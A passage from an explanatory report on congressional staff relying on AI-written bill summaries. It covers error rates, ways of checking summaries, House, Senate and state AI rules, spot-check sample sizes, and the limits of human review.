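After the initial rush, requests were about 6% lower than in the previous Congress, at least up to early 2026. The complaint about repairs could still be right, because each draft can take longer to fix even if the number of drafts doesn't rise. Burke told Congress that outside text often takes much longer to review, whether a person or a computer wrote it, and that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload".

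The office may also be less able to handle the extra work than its size suggests. It has 59% more attorneys than in the 116th Congress (2019–2020), but their average experience has fallen by 22%, and 58% of them have served for less than ten years. In the mammogram experiment, experience strongly affected how often people rejected wrong AI suggestions.

Politico's sources also had a concern that bears more directly on summaries. Staff who have AI draft their proposals aren't forced to "learn the issue as deeply", according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*. Drafting used to involve a lot of questioning. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes how Ward Hussey, the main drafter of tax law for much of the postwar period, grilled staff about their policy choices and the alternatives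 before drafting began. AI may have sped up the decline of this practice, which the same article argues was underway decades before chatbots, as outside groups supplied more text and experienced committee staff left.

An aide who knows a bill less well is worse at judging a summary of it. Suppose an aide asks a chatbot for a bill that makes grants mandatory for most clinics but optional for hospital-operated ones, and the draft accidentally bars hospital-operated clinics from grants altogether. If the aide asks for a summary in the same conversation, which contains both the request and the faulty draft, the model could easily describe the request instead of the draft. The summary would match what the aide expected, and the aide would send it on with the faulty bill.

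The House's lawyers might catch that mistake. Reviewers had found the errors that Politico's sources described, and Politico did not report that either chamber had voted on a bill written entirely by AI. Expert review works here, but it is slow and depends on people who understand the legal effect of the wording.

Some of the aides who sent these drafts probably had not checked them. Others may have treated the AI draft as a rough sketch, knowing that a lawyer would read every word and rewrite it. But when an aide reads an AI summary, usually no one else checks it afterward.

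### No documented case of a changed vote

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a wrong AI summary changing a vote, an amendment or a briefing. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near-harm from AI, has one entry under *Congressional staffers*, the Luna case. *Incident 1641*, as the entry is titled, describes leftover chatbot text and a later correction, but no decision made because of the text.

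AI output clearly contributed to lawmaking in some cases. Hulse's research helped a colleague write amendments to his bill on suicide threats, and Novstrup used an AI summary to argue for a bill. Neither account shows that the AI was wrong. In other cases, someone noticed an AI error, such as when McCullough's AI tool cited a nonexistent law. None of these accounts describes a decision that relied on an AI error.

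This offers little reassurance. A vote usually has several causes, including party, constituents and colleagues, so even the member may not know whether a summary changed it. An aide who relied on a bad summary may never find out that it was bad. One who does has little reason to disclose it, and a staffer told Politico that AI use still feels taboo.

If AI summaries were regularly causing members to vote against their own interests on prominent bills, lobbyists, opponents and reporters would probably have noticed by now. The absence of reported cases is some evidence that this isn't happening, but it is very weak evidence about obscure bills, where fewer people are looking and official summaries are scarcest.

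### Why cases can't give an error rate

The number of known cases depends on how many summaries people use, how often these are wrong and how often an error becomes public:

> public cases = summaries used × error rate × share of errors that become public

Suppose one legislature uses 100,000 AI summaries a year, 5% contain a material error and one error in 5,000 becomes public. Another uses 10,000, only 0.1% contain a material error and one in 10 becomes public. Both would have one public case:

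> 100,000 × 0.05 × 1/5,000 = 1
>
> 10,000 × 0.001 × 1/10 = 1

The first legislature's error rate is 50 times the second's. Nobody has published how many AI summaries any legislature uses or what share of errors become known, so the single congressional case in the database is consistent with almost any error rate.

Cases also tend to over-represent errors that are easy to see, because a pasted timestamp is easier to show in a screenshot than a missing exception. The complaints from the House's lawyers depend less on someone happening to notice an error, since reviewing drafts is their job. But Politico's sources did not say what share of AI drafts had serious errors, or how that compared with drafts by people.

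With fairly little effort, an office could estimate how often the AI summaries its staff use contain errors. It would have to keep every summary, including the ones nobody complained about, and have someone who knows the subject compare a random sample with the bills and the laws they amend.

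## Ways to check summaries and rules for using them

An office can check a summary against the bill in several ways, each of which catches some errors and misses others. The publicly known rules in Congress mostly protect private data and require people to make final decisions. They give staff little help in choosing how to check a summary.

### Links from each sentence to the bill

Some tools link each sentence of a summary to the section of the bill that supports it. These links make invented details easy to spot, and wrong dates nearly as easy. If a sentence mentions a $50,000 grant and the linked section contains no such amount, an aide can see the problem in under a minute.

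Links are less useful when a sentence misreads the section it cites, because a source that looks relevant can make a wrong claim more convincing, as seemed to happen with the dermatologists. Each link also points to only one place. A sentence about "grants to states" could link to the correct grant section, but the aide would have to open the definitions to learn that the bill excludes tribal nations. A sentence about current law needs a link to the existing statute as well as the bill.

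*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* describes a prototype for lawyers that adds grades to plain links. An LLM grades whether each citation is accurate, covers the claim and is sufficient to support it. A similar tool for bills could mark a link to the grant section as accurate but insufficient, because the definition of "state" is elsewhere.

These links can't reveal omissions, but a tool could reverse them by listing every section of the bill next to the summary sentences that cite it. If the summary of a 12-section bill cites only sections 2, 3, 5 and 9, the aide can skim the other eight for anything that matters to the district. This would reveal a repeal in the final section but not an exception inside section 3, because the summary already cites that section.

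### Checklists of key facts

A checklist of key facts can reveal omissions within a section. In the deposition prototype, an LLM reads a witness's testimony and lists the key facts, with the page and line numbers for each. It then marks each fact as fully present in the summary (2), partly present (1) or missing (0). The lawyer sees which facts are only partly present or missing, can click through to the testimony, and decides what to add.

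The prototype can also compare two summaries of the same testimony. It highlights facts that appear in both summaries in one colour and facts that appear in only one in other colours, and it lists separately any facts missing from both. An aide could not find those shared omissions just by asking a chatbot for two summaries and comparing them.

The developers set up the prototype with nine public transcripts from civil lawsuits, averaging about 3,760 lines. The prototype shows how a checklist could work, but the developers don't report how many important facts the AI-written list misses, so we don't know how many omissions it would catch.

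A checklist written by an LLM can also have gaps. Suppose a bill has 10 key facts, the summary omits four and the checklist omits three. If the gaps fall at random, the checklist will still flag about three of the summary's four omissions. But if the summary and the checklist both tend to omit short exceptions and late dates, the checklist might flag only one.

An aide can avoid some of this by writing the list, and can reuse most of it from bill to bill:

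- Who has to do something, and who only may?
- Who gets money, how much and in what form?
- Whom does the bill exclude, including through its definitions?
- When does it start, and when does it expire?
- What does current law require?

The prototype's developers also want users to be able to add their own facts and mark some as vital. A tax aide and a disability aide could then check the same summary against different lists, though they would still miss any provision that nobody thought to list.

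A word search is a useful extra check because it doesn't rely on a language model. Searching a bill for "except", "does not apply", "notwithstanding", "means" and "terminate" takes a few minutes and would find the exception for hospital-operated clinics. It would miss exceptions that are worded differently, and it could return hundreds of matches in a very long bill.

### Automated citation checkers

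Software can also look up sources and compare them with the claims. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested how well AI systems find false citations in American legal documents. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They also added 300 AI-written statements of what a court decided, of which 42 were correct. Some of the planted citations were to cases that did not exist, while others were to real cases but had the wrong page number, an altered quotation or a false description of the decision.

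The best system, GPT-5 with search tools, caught 84.4% of the errors. It caught 83.2% of the false descriptions, which are the errors most like a misleading sentence in a bill summary, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers.

It also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught (recall) with the share of warnings that are correct (precision), was only 55.0%. If both figures cover the same citations, the precision was:

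> (0.55 × 0.844) / (2 × 0.844 − 0.55) ≈ 0.41

About six in ten warnings would then be false alarms. Roughly a quarter of the citations in the test were false, so the share of false alarms would probably be higher in a document with fewer mistakes. A busy aide might soon start ignoring the warnings.

Checking citations would be easier for bills in some ways. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson attribute some of the failures to poor access to legal data and page numbers, whereas bills and federal statutes are free online and have numbered sections. But a citation checker only tests statements in the summary, so it would not detect omissions.

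The same study is a reason not to assume that better models will soon make checking unnecessary. The researchers gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents. Early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also included more citations in each document, which leaves more to check. The task was drafting, and GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so these rates don't apply to current bill summaries. They do show that error rates don't always fall from one model to the next.

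### Why a second AI may miss the same errors

Asking another model to check a summary takes little time or money, but the two models may make the same mistakes. Both were probably trained on many of the same texts, so both may treat a standard provision as present in a bill that lacks it. If both are given only the bill, neither has the text of current law to compare it with.

Suppose a model makes a material error in 5% of its summaries. A checker that misses one in five of those errors would leave 1% of the summaries flawed. If the checker misses four in five because it misreads the same clauses the model did, 4% would still be flawed, and the office might trust them more because they had passed a check.

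The deposition prototype may have this weakness because it uses two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the summaries and Claude 3 Haiku to evaluate them. An evaluator from a different company may share fewer of the summarizer's blind spots, but it could still share some.

Giving the checking model a different task probably helps more than switching to another brand of model. Fox and colleagues' judges found more omissions when they listed the facts in the source before looking for them in the note. An aide could similarly open a new conversation, paste in the bill and the law it amends, and ask for a list of every exception, definition and date with the exact wording. The aide, rather than the model, could then compare that list with the summary.

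### What the House and Senate require

The House's approach to AI began with five general principles, or "guardrails", that followed a private meeting in March 2024. The Committee on House Administration published them in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023), a series of progress reports that continued through 2024. Under the first principle, significant decisions "must ultimately rest with human experts". Others call for thorough testing of AI tools before staff use them, and for "considerations for disclosing" when AI has contributed to drafting legislation or other significant tasks. The committee disclosed in a footnote that an AI tool had helped make the document clearer partway through the drafting.

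The Committee on House Administration approved a formal AI policy in late August 2024. Nextgov's *House of Representatives adopts baseline policy for AI use* (2024) reported that the policy emphasised data privacy and protection. The committee's announcement, *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024), describes the policy as a foundation for later rules but doesn't list what staff may or may not do.

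The Washington Post obtained internal House and Senate policies on AI. According to its report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, House guidance bars staff from using AI to make personnel decisions or finalise legislation, from generating deepfakes, and from giving chatbots sensitive material such as constituents' information.

The ban on using AI to finalise legislation protects the text of a bill, which House lawyers usually review anyway. A summary is not legislation, so an aide could apparently paste an unchecked one into a memo without breaking this rule. The principle that people should make the important decisions adds little protection, because a member who votes relying on a wrong summary has still made the decision.

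The principle on testing could matter more, because House staff are now building their own summary tools. In July 2026, the House launched a programme that gives them a secure place to do so, with help from technical experts. The Committee on House Administration's announcement, *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline* (2026), lists bill summaries among the tasks staff are already building tools for, but doesn't mention accuracy tests. A shared set of bills with expert-checked key facts would let every office test its tool the same way.

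The Senate issued its AI policy around October 2025 and set up an AI Governance Board, according to its Sergeant at Arms (Hemingway, 2026, *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway*). It later approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for use with Senate data. The memo announcing the approval, reproduced in full in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, lists "summarizing information" among the routine tasks Copilot can help with. It explains how Copilot protects Senate data but doesn't include an instruction to check the output. Any such rule would have to come from the Senate's AI policy or from individual offices, to which the memo refers staff. The memo's assurances are about security, but an aide could easily take "approved" to mean that the tools are accurate.

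### Few staff know the rules, and nobody seems to enforce them

Most of the staffers the Post interviewed didn't know the rules. A former senior House aide whose office subscribed to ChatGPT and Claude said, "We just had a free-for-all."

Staff who break the House rules can lose their jobs or their access to AI tools, and can face fines or prison. But nobody the Post asked knew of a case in which the House or Senate had formally disciplined anyone. Violations are discovered mainly if staff report a colleague or themselves.

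Differences between the chambers add to the confusion. In AEI's *Can Congress Use AI*, a trainer from the POPVOX Foundation says that House staff can use Claude, but the Senate has not approved it. The trainer also says that the technology offices have provided little training on these tools because they want members to decide what their own staff should do. Hemingway, however, mentions an online training course in the Senate and an AI working group with more than 300 members from 78 Senate offices.

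Stricter enforcement might not be enough. Judges increasingly punish lawyers who file fabricated citations, yet Liu, Stammbach and Henderson identified more than 1,000 filings that contained them, and the number grows each year. Some lawyers told courts they had not had time to check. Since more people now use AI, there might have been more of these filings without the penalties. But congressional rules will probably do little when few staff know them and nobody appears to enforce them.

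### State and international rules

State legislatures vary even more. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Hooshidary, Canada and Clark, 2024), a report for the National Conference of State Legislatures, found that most policies applied to individual offices rather than a whole legislature. Some banned generative AI for legislative work, some advised caution, and others required a manager's permission or allowed only certain tools. In August 2026, the Post reported that many state legislatures still had no rules.

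State agencies sometimes face clearer requirements than legislatures do. A 2024 New Hampshire law, for example, requires agencies to include a disclosure in all materials they produce with generative AI. Such a label on a bill summary would warn readers who had not seen the chatbot's answer that they might need to check the summary.

In 2024, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines on AI that also emphasise human oversight. The guidelines are advisory, so each parliament decides whether to follow them.

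### What individual offices ask of staff

The most specific rules may come from individual members. In theory, a House office needs its own AI policy before it can get Copilot. A template for congressional offices, *Generative AI Use Policy*, recommends AI for summarising public documents and reports. It tells staff to "always fact-check outputs", but not how, or how long to spend on it. It also bans using AI to replace human judgement in voting decisions, and makes individuals responsible for the content they use.

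The template bars staff from entering draft legislation that is not yet public. This protects confidential plans, but it also prevents an aide from using AI to look for problems in a draft while they are still easy to fix. An office with a secure, approved tool might reasonably relax that rule.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's office has gone further than most in regulating how staff use AI. Slotkin told the Post that she didn't want to ban new tools, but "didn't want absolute schlock showing up in my memos". Her staff can use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to generate "final products" such as floor speeches. They must take AI training and can't upload personal information about constituents or the senator. The office also does unannounced spot checks.

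This policy is promising because it doesn't depend on staff reporting themselves. It also seems to cover internal memos, where bad summaries can cause much of their harm. However, the Post didn't report how many documents the office checks or whether anyone compares summaries with the bills. A check for AI-written prose would catch shoddy writing, but it could easily miss a well-written summary with a wrong date.

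### How many summaries to spot-check

Spot checks can be a good way to estimate how often summaries are wrong, if the office chooses them at random and checks enough of them. Suppose that 5% of summaries contain a material error and that the checker recognises every one. The chance of finding at least one flawed summary among 20 is:

> 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%

An office that checked 20 would therefore find nothing wrong more than a third of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one flawed summary, it would need to check 59:

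> 1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95

Checkers miss some errors. If they recognise only 60% of the flawed summaries, they will notice a problem in 3% of all summaries instead of 5%. The chance of finding at least one flawed summary in a sample of 20 then falls to 46%, and the office would need to check 99 summaries to raise that chance to 95%.

A clean result can therefore be misleading. Even with a perfect checker, an office that finds no errors in 20 summaries can be fairly confident only that the true share of flawed summaries is below about 14%.

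An office can find problems faster by checking the riskiest summaries first. If 10% of summaries of amending bills contain errors, checking 20 of them has an 88% chance of finding at least one that does. The result would not be a reliable estimate of the error rate across all the office's summaries, so the office should record these checks separately from the random ones.

Spot checks also leave errors in the summaries nobody checks. If 10 of 200 summaries are flawed and the office checks 20 at random, it will find one flawed summary on average and leave nine in use. Spot checks help mainly by leading the office to change the prompt, choose another tool or stop using AI for a certain kind of bill. Staff may also be more careful if they know a check could come at any time.

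### How CRS plans to divide the work

In response to its failed trial, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) is building an AI tool for a narrower task. At the June 2026 hearing, Karen Donfried explained that CRS had divided the work of summarizing a bill into separate steps, according to the Committee on House Administration. One early step is to identify which bills are heading to the floor, and Donfried thought an AI tool could be "very helpful" with this. Analysts would use the results to decide which bills to focus on, and they would still write the summaries.

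This is a sensible place to start because mistakes are easy to detect, whereas an error in an AI-written summary could go unnoticed for years. Within days or weeks, CRS will know which bills reached the floor and can count how many the tool missed. If the tool wrongly picks a bill, an analyst may write a summary earlier than necessary, but Congress still gets an accurate one.

The new system may do little for the bills that most need summaries. CRS already covers nearly all floor bills, if the unconfirmed 97% figure is right. Better predictions could give analysts more time before a vote, but obscure bills would benefit only if analysts used the time saved to write more summaries.

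Donfried hasn't ruled out AI-written summaries, and in 2024 the House committee strongly encouraged CRS to prioritise using AI for bill summaries and to consider other technical approaches in the meantime. Until a new test shows better results, dividing the work this way seems wiser than having analysts repair large numbers of bad drafts.

### Whether human review is a real safeguard

Most of these rules depend on a person catching the AI's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Green also argued that requiring it anyway makes faulty tools seem safe and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when the tools cause harm.

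This could happen in Congress. A chief of staff might buy a summary tool, give a junior aide 60 summaries to get through by morning and remind the aide to check everything. If a wrong summary reached the member, the aide would take the blame for signing off on it, even though the chief of staff chose the tool and set a deadline that made proper checking impossible.

The experiments on reviewers support the first step of Green's argument. Trained doctors followed bad advice, and telling students to verify an automated aid's instructions made little difference. Telling people to "always fact-check" is therefore weak protection on its own.

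Review has worked better under other conditions. Doctors removed most of the significant errors from speech-recognition notes, the House's lawyers found serious problems in AI-written bills, and CRS employees rejected nearly all the AI summaries they graded. The lawyers and CRS employees were experts with a specific task, and reviewing was part of their job.

An office could create similar conditions by setting aside time for checks and specifying what to compare with what. It also needs to measure whether the checks work, for example by adding 10 summaries with known errors to a month's reviews and removing them before anyone uses them. If staff catch six, they are probably catching about 60% of errors like these. If they also find three flawed summaries among 100 real ones, the true number is probably closer to five. Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate, and they may be easier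 to spot than real ones, but the office would still learn far more from this test than from a signed promise to check.

Green's own proposal is broadly similar. It would require agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they adopt a tool, and it would let the public review their case. A full public process seems reasonable for a tool that produces official summaries for a whole legislature, but it would be excessive for a summary that helps an aide sort bills.

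### How much checking is worth the time

Checking everything thoroughly would use up most of the time that AI saves. Suppose that an office follows 200 bills a month. Reading and summarising each one without AI takes 45 minutes, or 150 hours in total. Reading an AI summary takes three minutes, and comparing it with the full bill and current law takes another 35. For all 200 bills, that is:

> 200 × (3 + 35) minutes ≈ 127 hours

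The office would save only about 23 hours. Now suppose that it fully checks the 10 bills on which it will advise the member how to vote. It spends 15 minutes on each of 30 bills that will appear in memos, and fully checks a random 20 of the other 160. The total becomes:

> (200 × 3) + (10 × 35) + (30 × 15) + (20 × 35) = 2,100 minutes, or 35 hours

This saves 115 hours and focuses the checks where errors would do the most harm. The times are invented, and a long tax bill could take days to check, but the second approach will usually take far less time because most bills never need a decision from the office.

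The table suggests how an office might set its levels of checking. The scheme is inferred from evidence on which errors are common, which are hard to notice and how reviewers behave. Nobody appears to have tested it on legislative staff.

| Use of the summary | Suggested check |
|---|---|
| Sorting bills by subject or priority | Search every bill for terms that matter to the district, and fully check a random sample of summaries |
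| Background in an internal memo | Compare each claim with the bill and current law, go through a list of standard questions, and search for exceptions |
| Advice on a vote, an amendment or a public statement | Read the relevant parts of the bill, its definitions and the law it amends, and ask CRS or a committee expert about anything unclear |

The first row includes searches because an omission can lead an aide to discard a bill too early. If the summary of a clinic bill doesn't mention hospitals, an aide sorting by summary alone might never open the bill. Searching the bill's text for "hospital" would find it.

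Sometimes a bill of several hundred pages arrives hours before a vote, and nobody has time for the third level. The aide can then check the provisions that matter most to the member and tell the member which parts of the advice rest on an unchecked AI summary. The member may still vote the same way, but might be more cautious about describing the bill in public.

Summaries can also move from one use to another without anyone deciding they should. An aide might copy a sentence from a sorting list into a memo, and a press secretary might then copy it into a statement. A short label such as "AI summary of the introduced version, not checked" would warn both of them. Naming the version would also help after a committee rewrites the bill, when even a carefully checked summary may be wrong.
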